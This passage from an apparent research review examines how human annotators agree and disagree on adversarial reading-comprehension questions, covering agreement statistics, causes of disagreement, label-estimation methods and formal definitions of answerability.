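In the middle three rows both annotators score 0, so kappa treats all three as the same agreement. But a researcher should react differently to each. The same "wrong" answer from two annotators working independently is a reason to recheck the gold answer. Two different wrong answers suggest that the passage is confusing, and a blank suggests that one annotator found no answer.

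The distinction matters most when people fail many items. In the synthetic set, the reconstructed figures imply that both annotators passed about 53% of the items, both failed 38%, and they split on the other 9%. We don't know whether their answers matched on the roughly 300 items that both failed, so they could have given different answers to nearly half of the questions and still had a kappa of 0.81.

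In an extreme case, two annotators who left every answer blank without reading the questions would pass every unanswerable question and fail every answerable one. If the set contained both kinds, kappa would be exactly 1. As James notes, agreement shows that annotators are consistent, but it is not evidence that they are measuring the right thing.

Score agreement can also be too low, because a reader who understood the passage but selected only part of the gold answer scores 0.

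### Agreement on text spans

Researchers have to compare spans to measure whether two people gave the same answer. Kappa is awkward for this because there are so many possible answers. A 120-word passage contains 7,260 continuous spans, so the chance of two people picking the same one at random is close to zero, and correcting for it changes little. The common alternative is to treat one annotator's spans as the gold answers and calculate the other's F1. James describes the version that counts only exact matches of whole spans. When each person marks one span per question, this F1 equals the share of identical answers. Word-overlap F1 also counts partial matches.

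F1 does not correct for chance, and long selections overlap by accident more than short ones. Krippendorff's alpha can correct for chance if it uses lack of overlap as its measure of disagreement. The gamma coefficient aligns the spans that different people marked, then corrects for chance. Neither alpha nor gamma has an accepted scale for what counts as good agreement.

Blank answers need separate treatment. Suppose two annotators both leave 45 of 100 questions blank, both answer another 45 with an average overlap of 0.70, and only one of them answers each of the remaining 10. Scoring matching blanks as 1 and the last 10 questions as 0 gives an average of 0.77. Two separate results are more informative: the annotators agreed on whether to answer 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80, and their answers overlapped by 0.70 on average when both answered.

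## Why people disagree about adversarial questions

An agreement coefficient shows how often annotators differ but not why, and the reason affects how to interpret a model's failure. If one annotator misread the passage, the question may still be sound. If the question has two reasonable readings, the model may have followed a different one from the answer key.

Many of the examples below come from BoolQ, whose questions are real Google searches rather than questions written to trick a model. Annotators looked for a Wikipedia passage that answered each question and recorded "yes" or "no" (*BoolQ*, 2019). The dataset leaves out questions they marked as not answerable.

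### Ambiguous questions

*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of questions about images, defines an ambiguous item as one where annotators respond to different underlying questions. It distinguishes this from missing information, where everyone understands the question but the image does not show the answer. The BoolQ question "do you need a visa to visit oman" can cause both problems. Two annotators may imagine travelers of different nationalities, while a third decides the passage doesn't give enough information to answer.

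People sometimes disagree because the passage supports both answers. Rosenthal, Bornea and colleagues (2021), in *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, had annotators answer BoolQ questions again without seeing the recorded answers, and mark the sentences that supported "yes" or "no". One question was "Do you need to say check in chess?" According to its passage, players usually announce check in informal games but rarely in formal competitions. Different annotators marked conflicting evidence for 40 (16.2%) of the 247 questions they all saw. The passages were about five times as long as BoolQ's own, which left more room for conflicts.

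### Several acceptable spans

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe their entry in a competition to write questions that fool a reading model. In one question, they asked for the "full location" of a television show's plot. Their answer was a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean, and the model's was "South Pacific Ocean".

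People could reasonably choose either the shorter or the longer span. But Wu and colleagues did not accept partial gold answers in the Wikipedia-edit study, so anyone who chose the shorter span would have failed, even though the instruction was to pick the shortest one.

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit, but it doesn't distinguish an acceptable variant from a wrong answer. The two locations score 0.6. Another question is what Eric Fellner was working on, and the correct answer is a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model gave only the title of the first film, which is wrong but scores 0.8.

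### Inference, assumptions and outside knowledge

People also differ on how much they may infer. Sulem, Hay and Roth, who added "I don't know" answers to BoolQ, give the example of a woman who "married a lawyer from New-York". The sentence does not say whether she married in New York, but a hasty reader might assume she did.

Other cases are harder to settle because the passage only implies an answer. For "Can the Queen dissolve parliament?", Rosenthal and colleagues used a passage stating that in 2015 Parliament dissolved automatically for the first time, "as opposed to being dissolved by Royal Proclamation". This implies that the Queen had dissolved earlier parliaments. The annotators could label such evidence as a weak "yes" or "no", and for about 12% of the BoolQ questions they found only weak evidence.

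A question can also have a false presupposition, meaning that it assumes something untrue. The SQuAD question about a fourth source of tumor antigens assumes that the passage gives four, when it gives three. "Is Creole a pidgin of French?", from TyDi QA, treats Creole as one language, although the word covers many. One annotator may silently correct the question and answer it for French-based creoles, while another may reject it.

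Outside knowledge causes similar disputes. *Q. Can Knowledge Graphs be used to Answer Boolean Questions?* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2020) discusses the BoolQ question "is anne with an e filmed on pei". The passage says that the series is partly filmed in Prince Edward Island, so the reader has to know the abbreviation, which few people would object to. But another BoolQ question is whether the ring finger is connected to the heart. Its passage describes the old belief that a special vein links them and calls it inaccurate because all the fingers have similar veins. The gold answer is "no". *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) objects that this does not show the finger is unconnected. Anyone who knows that blood from every finger returns to the heart could answer "yes".

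### Damaged text

When the text is faulty, as in the "World War V" paragraph, annotators may disagree about whether to repair it. Synthetic perturbations cause far more of this damage than Wikipedia edits do. In *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), a different team from the Wikipedia-edit study's, replaced a quarter of the words in SQuAD passages with words that a program rated as similar. For example, "Microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". When people checked 100 perturbed passages, they found that the meaning survived in 65% of cases after word replacement and in 83% after paraphrasing.

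They also developed a more aggressive paraphrase. A program found the five words in the passage that most affected the model's answer, and the paraphraser had to avoid them. Many of these words also appeared in the question. In their example, the question is who led the Broncos with 105 receptions, and the original passage states that Demaryius Thomas led the team with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards. The new version calls him a "veteran earman" who "was leading a team of 1,304 yards" and does not mention the receptions. The model named another player, and the researchers counted this as a successful attack. A reader can still guess Thomas, but the sentence no longer supports that answer. On 1,000 questions, this method lowered the model's F1 from 89.96 to 84.55, probably in part because the paraphrase made some questions unanswerable.

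### Difficulty and inattention

Some questions have one right answer that people find hard to reach. One BoolQ question is whether the movie *Insomnia* was based on a book, and the passage says that a writer adapted the screenplay into a novel. The gold answer is "no", but a reader who notices only that there is a book may answer "yes".

Dzendzik and colleagues read 200 errors that a BERT model made on BoolQ. They considered 77% to be genuine mistakes by the model and attributed 9% to difficult questions, some of which depended on opinion. In almost 6%, the gold answer was wrong, and in 8%, the passage did not adequately support the answer.

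Inattention is the least interesting cause of disagreement, but it is always present. It is easiest to see in natural language inference, a task in which people read a text and decide whether a statement is definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one item, a man sees "Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the statement is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgements of this item, of which 94 were entailment, 5 neutral and 1 contradiction. The contradiction judgement was almost certainly a slip.

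Nie and colleagues tried to exclude careless workers. Candidates had to label five easy items correctly, and 39.9% failed. The researchers then mixed easy items into the real work and blocked workers who missed too many. Even so, the remaining workers correctly labeled only about 92% of items on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed.

### What adversarial methods add

All of these causes except badly damaged text are common in ordinary datasets. Few studies have counted the causes separately, so the last column below is partly inferred from how researchers build the tests.

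| Cause | Ordinary example | What makes it more common |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | Visas for Oman | Keeping items that models fail |
| Several acceptable spans | "Thousands" and "thousands of years" | Writing questions that need long answers |
| Unclear limits on inference | The Queen and Parliament | Writing questions that need common sense |
| False assumption | Creole as one language | Writing unanswerable questions that look answerable |
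| Outside knowledge | The ring finger | Writing questions that need common sense |
| Damaged text | Occasional vandalism | Synthetic perturbation |
| Difficulty | *Insomnia* and the novel | Adversarial writing and selection |
| Inattention | Adrin's pistols | Long or tiring tasks |

Romero Diaz and colleagues report that the strategies that worked for them were asking for complete answers, requiring an understanding of the whole paragraph, relying on common sense, and choosing names that appeared several times in the passage. Each strategy makes a question harder for a model but also gives validators more to disagree about. The team adds that many of its successful questions were unnatural.

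### Agreement on adversarial and ordinary questions

Few studies directly compare agreement on adversarial and ordinary questions. Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned writers to produce one kind or the other, but they mainly studied how well models perform after training on the questions. Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues also assigned writers at random in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), and they published agreement figures. The writers produced 4,340 multiple-choice questions, half of them adversarial, about passages from the same seven sources. Five other workers answered each question. The researchers used two of those answers, chosen at random, to check the question, and the other three to measure human accuracy.

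| | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of two validators chose the writer's answer | 92.0% | 88.7% |
| Both chose it | 68.7% | 62.7% |
| Only one chose it (calculated) | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Cohen's kappa (calculated) | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy of the other three by majority, on questions in the first row | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The differences are small but consistent, and with about 2,170 questions of each kind they are unlikely to be due to chance. Validators disagreed on more of the adversarial questions, but the calculated kappa is slightly higher for those questions when each validator is treated as either matching the writer's answer or not. This is the base-rate effect again, and someone who looked only at kappa would conclude that adversarial writing had improved agreement.

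The averages also combine sources with different results. For passages from graduate admission exams, human accuracy was 94.1% on ordinary questions and 83.9% on adversarial ones. For children's stories, accuracy was slightly higher on the adversarial questions.

These results may understate the effect of a successful attack because some of the adversarial questions didn't fool the model. Writers could submit a question after three failed attempts, and the model answered 27.1% of the valid adversarial questions correctly. The results also combine the effect of writing questions to fool the model with the effect of selecting questions it misses. Comparing the adversarial questions with ordinary ones that the same model missed would help separate these effects.

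### Writing questions alone, in pairs and in threes

Romero Diaz and colleagues had their own disagreements while writing. The three, all with postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, wrote 100 questions for the competition, some alone and some together. The platform used the same 40% F1 threshold as Bartolo and colleagues, and the writers thought it wrongly scored ten of their successes as failures, such as the one about the film sequel.

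| | One writer | Two writers | Three writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 49 | 37 | 14 |
| Fooled the model | 21 (43%) | 19 (51%) | 5 (36%) |
| Including successes the platform missed | 26 (53%) | 23 (62%) | 6 (43%) |
| Working time per success, all writers added together | 26 min | 46 min | 74 min |
| Time on the clock per success (calculated) | 26 min | 23 min | 25 min |

The success rates are too close, and the groups too small, to show that pairs write better questions. The effect on labor is clearer. Adding people hardly changed the elapsed time per success, so person-hours rose almost in proportion to group size. The writers still recommend working in pairs, mainly because it made the task less tedious.

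Each writer also rated every question from 0 to 3 for how confident they were that it would fool the model. The correlations between their ratings were weak to moderate, and the writers suggest that the resulting debates slowed the group sessions. The groups were not randomly assigned, and the solo writer's success rate rose from 0% in the first session to 61% in the fourth, so practice may also have affected the comparison. More importantly, the ratings are predictions about a model, so three people can agree completely on the right answer to a question and still disagree about whether the model will answer it correctly.

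### Disagreement that more annotators do not remove

In 2019, Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree about inference judgements only through carelessness, in which case asking more people would reveal the right answer. According to Nie and colleagues, 50 people judged each item on a graded scale instead of choosing one of three labels, which produced about 19,840 judgements. The disagreements were reproducible, so they were not just noise.

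Nie and colleagues kept the three labels and collected 100 judgements per item for their ChaosNLI dataset. They chose 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, two inference datasets, using only items where just three of the five original annotators had agreed on the label. They also included all 1,532 items from the development set of a third dataset, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations.

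The larger groups overturned the original majority label for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Sometimes the larger group mostly agreed. Three of five people had originally thought that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the next 100 chose neutral. Other items still divided people. Given a text about a person gliding with a huge parachute and the statement that the person is falling to safety, 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

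Nie and colleagues checked whether such splits were stable by collecting another 100 judgements from new people for 200 items from each dataset. They compared the two groups using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The distance was 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, so the groups split in much the same way. But they chose the same majority label on only 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, because even 100 people do not give a stable majority when opinion is evenly divided.

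The researchers picked the SNLI and MNLI items for their low agreement, so these rates do not apply to the full datasets. The rates also do not show how often people would disagree about reading comprehension questions, because they come from inference judgements. Those judgements are most relevant to unanswerable questions, where the reader also has to decide whether a text contains enough information to support a conclusion.

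Nie and colleagues also found that the models of the time were about 90% accurate on the items with the most agreement and about 50% accurate on those with the least. Selecting items that such models get wrong will therefore tend to favor items that annotators disagree on, even if nobody wrote them to be adversarial.

More recent work treats this variation as something to explain. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that differences in inference judgements are inherent to understanding language, and proposes that systems first detect ambiguity, then write out the possible readings and judge each one. For the parachute item, the readings might be that the person is in danger or that they are gliding for fun.

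### Low agreement as a measure of difficulty

Wu, Arendt and Volkova treated low agreement among SQuAD's annotators as a sign that a question was complex. They replaced some letters with lookalikes, then compared annotator agreement with the confidence of BERT models on the questions the models now answered wrongly. The models were generally confident even when the annotators had disagreed.

The measure doesn't separate difficulty from most of the other causes of disagreement. The question about how long people have lived in the Jacksonville area is easy, yet its annotators gave both "thousands" and "thousands of years" as answers. Annotators can also agree perfectly on a hard question if they all choose the same tempting wrong answer. SQuAD questions have between one and six recorded answers, and agreement can't be measured when there is only one.

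Giving annotators more time to reread the passage would help distinguish the causes of disagreement. It should reduce disagreement that comes from difficulty or haste, but may not reduce disagreement about what the question means.

### Estimating labels and error rates together

A majority vote gives careless annotators as much weight as careful ones. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates and each item's true label at the same time. Suppose that A, B and C judge whether 200 questions are answerable. All three agree on 90. B disagrees with the other two on 42, C on another 42, and A on 26. For simplicity, assume that half of the questions are answerable and that each person errs equally often on answerable and unanswerable ones.

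1. Take the majority judgement as a first guess at each label. A matches it on 174 of the 200 questions (87%), and B and C on 158 each (79%).
2. Use these rates to find the probability of each label. Suppose A calls a question unanswerable, and B and C call it answerable. If it is answerable, the chance of these judgements is 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.081. If it is not, the chance is 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.038. The probability that it is answerable is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.038), or 68%.
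3. Estimate everyone's accuracy again, counting this question as 68% answerable and 32% unanswerable. A's accuracy becomes 85%, and B's and C's 74%.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the figures stop changing. They settle at 90% for A and 70% for B and C.

With the final rates, the chances in step 2 become 0.049 and 0.081, so the probability that the question is answerable falls to 38%. The method's label now matches A's instead of the majority's, as it does on all 26 questions where A was outvoted. The full version allows each validator's error rate to differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, because a validator may often miss unanswerable questions but rarely reject answerable ones.

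The method assumes that every item has one true label and that, given this label, annotators make independent mistakes. If A reads strictly while B and C accept reasonable inferences, one side will appear to make more errors, even though the two sides are following different rules.

More data does not solve this problem. In one ChaosNLI item, a group of men go out for a drink and see an attractive woman at the bar. For the statement that they did not appreciate her figure, 56 people chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral. Suppose the method estimates that each person is right 80% of the time and treats these two labels as the only options, equally likely before any votes are counted. Each extra vote for a label multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Contradiction is 12 votes ahead, so its odds are 4¹², or nearly 17 million to one, even though people were divided nearly in half. A split of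 56 to 44 would be very unlikely if everyone were 80% accurate, which is a sign that the assumptions are wrong, but the estimated label does not show this.

### Discarding contested items or keeping them

Nie and colleagues argue that researchers should compare models with the whole distribution of human answers, at least for tasks that study how people use language. The opposite approach is to remove questions that people cannot agree on, as Vendrow and colleagues did with ambiguous questions when they cleaned older tests.

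Removing contested items makes a robustness test easier to interpret, because a wrong answer to a clear question is good evidence of weakness. But it can also remove much of the test. If Sugawara and colleagues had kept only questions where both validators chose the writer's answer, they would have lost more of the adversarial questions (37.3%) than of the ordinary ones (31.3%). Some of those would have been hard questions with good answers, so a test without them may miss real weaknesses. Removing contested items also hides evidence that a perturbation made clear questions contested.

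Keeping the full distribution of annotators' judgments preserves information that a majority label loses. Suppose 90 of 100 people call a question unanswerable given the original passage, but only 55 do after an edit. A model that abstained before the edit and answers after it would count as failing, because the majority label is still "unanswerable". But people's judgments also shifted toward "answerable", so the model's change is poor evidence of weakness.

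The main drawback is the number of judgements needed. The larger challenge set from the Wikipedia-edit study has 442 questions, so collecting 100 judgements for both versions of each would take 88,400 judgements and cost £35,360 at the study's rate of 40 pence per item. A distribution also includes people's careless mistakes, and it is awkward to use for span answers because differently worded answers can mean the same thing. A chat model usually gives one answer, so researchers would have to sample it repeatedly to compare distributions.

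For most robustness tests, the sensible compromise is to count model failures only on items that people agree about, and to report separately how many items became contested after the perturbation. This needs far fewer than 100 judgements per item, although a small panel will misclassify some items, as the example of the woman with the headphones shows.

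## What a theory of answerability would have to define

Studies of perturbed questions usually define answerability by the procedure that tests for it. Wu and colleagues consider an adversarial example valid if people can still find the correct answer, which they test by having two or three students try. Other researchers can repeat this procedure, but it does not specify what the students were judging. If two students fail, the question may have no answer, or the students may have missed it, and the verdict is the same in both cases. A theory would have to define what makes a question answerable separately from how it is tested.

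### Six things to specify

Whether an item is answerable depends on at least six choices. The Wikipedia-edit study made some of them explicitly.

| Choice | Why it matters | Wikipedia-edit study |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The next paragraph may contain the answer | The edited paragraph only |
| Background knowledge | Readers may use it to fill gaps or correct errors | Not stated |
| Standard of support | The text may prove an answer or only suggest it | Not stated |
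| Readers | An expert may see what a novice misses | University students in the UK and China |
| Time and tools | A search engine can supply what the text lacks | No limits reported |
| Share who must succeed | Readers differ | Two of at most three |

Small differences in wording can change the standard of support. The instructions told the students to leave the answer blank if they "believe" a question cannot be answered, but the paper says they could do so if they were "confident" of it. A student who is 60% sure that a passage contains no answer would leave a blank under the first wording and probably choose a span under the second.

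With these choices made, the condition can be written out. Let T be the text, Q the question, A the gold answer and B the permitted background knowledge. The item is answerable if it meets two conditions:

1. **Support.** T and B together support A as an answer to Q, to the chosen standard, and do not support an incompatible answer equally well. If A is "unanswerable", T and B support no answer to that standard.
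2. **Recovery.** At least the chosen share of the chosen readers would give A, with the time and tools allowed.

An item that meets the support condition is sound, because its gold answer is right. A human check measures only recovery, and researchers infer support from recovery.

The Jacksonville paragraph with "World War V" shows how the choices work. The question is what the city suffered from following World War I, and the gold answer is "unanswerable". Suppose that T is this paragraph alone, B is a knowledge of English without any history, and the text must state an answer or logically imply one. The paragraph then supports no answer about World War I, so the item is sound. Now suppose that 70% of students would leave the answer blank. The item is answerable if half of the readers must succeed, but not if 90% must. (A single share also mixes strong readers with weak ones, which item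 response models can separate.)

Changing B can reverse the first result. Readers who are allowed to use their knowledge of history will try to correct the numeral. If the standard is the most likely reading, the gold answer is right for those who restore "II" and wrong for those who restore "I". With a search engine they would find an intact copy of the article, but the text would then include more than the paragraph.

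### An existing definition

A definition from research on retrieval-augmented generation covers much of the support condition. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether these systems fail because they misread the retrieved text or because the text does not contain the answer. They define a text as sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. The definition does not require a gold answer, and a text can be sufficient even when the gold answer is wrong.

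Joren and colleagues use "plausible" only for the type of answer, so a question about a birthplace needs a location. They also require enough information for a definitive answer, and count incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information as insufficient. "Plausible" on its own sounds like a weak standard because crowdworkers wrote each of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to have a plausible wrong answer.

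Under their standard, readers may combine up to four facts but may not assume connections that the text leaves out. In their examples, knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to conclude that Bob was. It is enough if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Another example is the question of which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend makes it sufficient. The reader needs some geography to see this, so B includes common knowledge, although Joren and colleagues exclude specialized knowledge. The standard is also lower than proof, since Ali could live in Texas and be on vacation in France. The researchers say only that France is "almost certain".

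They allow a text to be sufficient even if the answer it contains is false. If the Jacksonville vandal had typed "World War I", the paragraph would still be sufficient and its answer would be "rapid urban sprawl". This is the right choice for a reading test, which is not supposed to measure knowledge of Florida's history.

Different definitions of answerability can lead to different labels for a large share of a dataset. MuSiQue is a set of questions that each require two to four connected facts, and Joren and colleagues sampled 500 from its standard "answerable" subset. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied their definition, it classified the context as insufficient for 55.4% of them. Some of these classifications may be wrong. The model had matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases from other datasets, and its error rate would have to be far higher on MuSiQue to explain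 the whole disagreement.

The definition does not mention readers, so it has nothing to say about recovery.

### Questions as sets of possible answers

Philosophers and linguists have a more general account of support. According to Wiśniewski's *Semantics of Questions* (2015), attempts to analyze questions with modern formal logic began in the 1920s and made substantial progress from the 1960s on. Much of that work builds on the philosopher Charles Hamblin's principle that understanding a question means being able to tell which replies would answer it. Hamblin's 1973 theory treats a question as the set of its possible answers.

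The difficulty is defining a possible answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry gives the example "Who is coming for dinner tonight?" Someone might reply "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming" or "I don't know". Under Hamblin's theory, only the first is a possible answer, but the theory has no clear criterion for excluding the others.

The logicians Groenendijk and Stokhof use a stricter notion and consider only complete answers, which exclude one another and together cover every possibility. A question divides all possible situations into cells, one for each complete answer. Suppose Denver played Carolina in a game that could not end in a draw. The question "Who won the game?" has two cells, one containing all the situations in which Denver won and the other all those in which Carolina won.

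In reading comprehension, let I be the set of situations compatible with both the text and the background knowledge. The text settles the question if I lies within one cell, and leaves it open if I overlaps two or more. It contradicts the gold answer if I doesn't overlap that answer's cell.

| Text | Effect on the question | Gold answer "Denver" |
|---|---|---|
| "Denver won the game" | Settles it | Right |
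| "Denver lost the game" | Settles it the other way | Contradicted |
| "Denver played in the rain" | Leaves it open | Unsupported |

The second text settles the question only if B includes who the other team was and the rule about draws. If the question were who won a four-team tournament, learning that Denver lost would rule out one answer and leave three. Groenendijk and Stokhof call this a partial answer. A validator who has only a partial answer must guess or leave a blank, and few instructions specify which.

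On this account, "unanswerable" is a claim that the text leaves the question open, rather than an answer to the question. A validator can confirm an ordinary answer by finding one supporting sentence, but must search the whole passage to confirm that there is no answer.

The account has trouble with questions that have several good answers. One of Groenendijk and Stokhof's examples is "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" A complete answer would list every shop that sells one, but the person asking needs only one shop. A later theory, inquisitive semantics, counts any response that resolves the issue as an answer, so naming one shop can be enough. Whoever writes the rules for a human check faces the same choice when a passage lists several causes or examples and the gold answer contains one of them.

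A worse problem arises when the text conflicts with the background knowledge. If B includes the fact that there have been only two world wars, no possible situation is compatible with both B and the vandalized Jacksonville paragraph, so I is empty. An empty set lies within every cell, so by the definition above, the paragraph would settle every question in favor of every possible answer, which is absurd.

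A usable definition therefore needs a rule for conflicts. If the text always overrides background knowledge, the imaginary war took place and the question about World War I remains unanswered. If readers should instead make the smallest sensible correction to the text, they must again choose between numerals. Semantics can show what follows from either rule but doesn't provide a reason to prefer one.

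### False presuppositions

Some questions have no answer because they assume something false. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that "The king of France is wise" is neither true nor false when France has no king, because the sentence presupposes that there is one. The entry *Presupposition* (2011) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts semantic models of this kind with pragmatic ones, such as Robert Stalnaker's, in which a presupposition is something speakers take for granted.

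Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel applied the idea of presupposition to questions in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a true answer only when that statement is true. "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" presupposes that the country had exactly one president that year. Belnap and Steel call a denial of this a corrective answer, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof mention the alternative of treating the denial as one of the possible answers.

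SQuAD-style datasets use the label "unanswerable" for at least three different situations:

- The presupposition may well be true, but the text doesn't give the answer. Jacksonville probably did suffer from something after World War I.
- The text leaves the presupposition itself open. The passage on tumor antigens describes three possible sources, which neither establishes nor rules out a fourth.
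- The presupposition is false. In a question discussed below, a program replaced the name of a fort to produce "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?"

Abstaining is a sensible response to the first two. For the third, the most helpful reply is that nobody renamed Oppenheimer, but many scoring rules would mark that reply wrong. Wu and colleagues, for example, detected abstentions by searching chat models' responses for phrases such as "unanswerable" and "it is not possible". "Oppenheimer was never renamed" contains none of the phrases they searched for, so it would count as a failure to abstain.

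Some question-answering tests handle false presuppositions separately. FreshQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time, distinguishes "True Premise" from "False Premise" questions. Joren and colleagues used 452 true-premise questions and left out the false-premise ones because they are designed to mislead. It is unclear how their definition would apply to a false-premise question, because a text that shows the premise to be false contains everything needed for a good reply but no answer of the type the question asks for.

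### Errors relative to a judge

Research on adversarial examples assumes a reference judge who labels every input correctly, and measures a model against that judge instead of analyzing the meaning of questions. Let x be the original item and x′ the changed one. M(x) is the model's response to the original, and J(x) is the judge's. There are three ways to define a failure on the changed item.

| Failure | Meaning |
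|---|---|
| M(x′) ≠ M(x) | The model changed its response |
| M(x′) ≠ J(x) | The model departed from the correct answer to the original |
| M(x′) ≠ J(x′) | The model departed from the correct answer to the changed item |

Audits of answer churn use the first definition. Most robustness tests use the second, because they keep the old gold answer. Only the third measures whether the model responded correctly to the input it received. The second and third agree when J(x′) = J(x), and a human validity check is supposed to establish that equality.

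If the vandal had typed "World War I", the judge would have changed the label from "unanswerable" to "rapid urban sprawl". A model that changed its answer in the same way would fail under the first two definitions but be correct under the third.

The approach depends on a judge, and real judges disagree. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers trained to keep their labels when pixels change very slightly. They generated 1,008 images that pairs of these classifiers put in different categories, such as lion and race car. For each image, ten people chose between the two categories.

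On images designed to make one classifier disagree with another, its predictions matched people's choices only about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched a participant's choice 85% to 87% of the time. A classifier can therefore be stable under small changes and still place category boundaries very differently from people.

Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 classifiers that were not used to generate the images. On average, these classifiers agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. With two options and that level of human agreement, a model that always chose the majority category would match between 81% and 90% of individual judgements. A definition must therefore state whether J is one person, a majority or the whole distribution of responses. It must also state which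 responses J may give. These participants had to choose one of two categories and could not answer that an image showed neither.

### Changes that should alter the answer

Robustness tests usually alter the input in ways that should preserve the answer, and penalize models for changing their answers. But when J(x′) differs from J(x), a model that keeps its old answer is wrong. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this kind of failure in image classifiers. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) looked for it in a BERT model they had trained on SQuAD 2.0.

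Their program changed a question by replacing names with other names of the same type, or words with other words of the same part of speech. An attack succeeded if the model gave its original answer with a higher probability than before. For example, one passage describes how Spanish forces attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. The model answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98 when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to. When the program replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability rose to 0.99.

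With a large search budget, word replacement succeeded on up to 95% of questions and name replacement on 54.7%. Welbl and colleagues then inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind. They called an attack valid if the new question required a different answer or had none.

| Changed question | Word replacement | Name replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 51% | 84% |
| Same answer as before | 15% | 5% |
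| Incoherent | 24% | 5% |
| Syntax error | 10% | 6% |

Multiplying the success rates by the valid shares gives about 48% for words and 46% for names. Word replacement had looked far more effective, but nearly all of its advantage came from invalid questions. (These are rough figures, since a question with one invalid attack may also have a valid one.)

The valid share also depends on the definition. If "unanswerable" is the right response to an incoherent question such as "Who built the monks?", a model that answers it has made a mistake, and the valid share for word replacement rises from 51% to 75%. Welbl and colleagues didn't count incoherent questions as valid because they wanted natural questions.

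The Wikipedia-edit study's check, applied here with the old gold answers, would reject the valid attacks, because people would no longer give the old answer, and accept the invalid ones, whose answer had stayed the same. A check of human answerability must first establish the correct answer to the changed item.

SQuAD 1.1 doesn't define what a model should do with an unanswerable question, so J(x′) does not exist for those items. With the same small search budget, name replacement succeeded on 70% of questions in SQuAD 1.1 and 34% in SQuAD 2.0, but Welbl and colleagues found the 70% figure difficult to interpret because of this missing definition.

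Correcting undersensitivity can also go too far. Welbl and colleagues added questions with replaced names to the training data and labelled them unanswerable. This reduced the attack's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9%, and the model's score on ordinary unanswerable questions rose from 76.0 to 80.7. But its F1 on answerable questions fell from 77.1 to 72.2. A test would favor a model that ignores details if every change preserved the answer, and one that abstains too often if every change removed it.

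In *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020), crowdworkers rewrote BoolQ questions to reverse the answer, adding or removing up to four words. Three other workers then checked each new question by answering it with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph", and the researchers dropped questions that had no majority or a majority for the last option. This produced about 17,000 questions from 4,000 originals, with the workers' answers supplying the labels for the changed versions.

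In that first round, the workers could see all the rewritten versions of a question together, so Khashabi and colleagues had people answer each question again on its own. This time they allowed only "yes" or "no". Someone who now found a question unanswerable had to guess, so the researchers could detect the problem only if the guesses disagreed.

### Where human success is misleading

Human success is neither necessary nor sufficient for an item to be sound. Four kinds of case show this.

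*The answer follows from the text, but most readers miss it.* Suppose a question requires four facts scattered through a long passage, and a reader has an 80% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, 0.8⁴, or 41%, of readers reach the answer. The item would then pass 37% of the time under the rule that two of three readers must succeed, even though its gold answer is right and every step is easy.

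*Readers restore damaged text from memory.* A SQuAD paragraph states that precipitation falls under gravity. If a program deleted "under gravity", most adults could still say what causes precipitation to fall, but the paragraph would no longer support their correct answer. Requiring readers to select a span from the passage prevents this only if "gravity" doesn't also appear elsewhere in it.

Giving the question to other people without the passage would show how many already know the answer. Judging by models, it would not catch every case. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient, often on questions they had failed without any text. An incomplete passage can therefore still help a reader guess.

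*The answer string is still in the text, but it is no longer correct.* After "won" is changed to "lost", a hurried reader may still select "Denver" as the winner. If two readers made this mistake, they would validate a gold answer that the text contradicts, and a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

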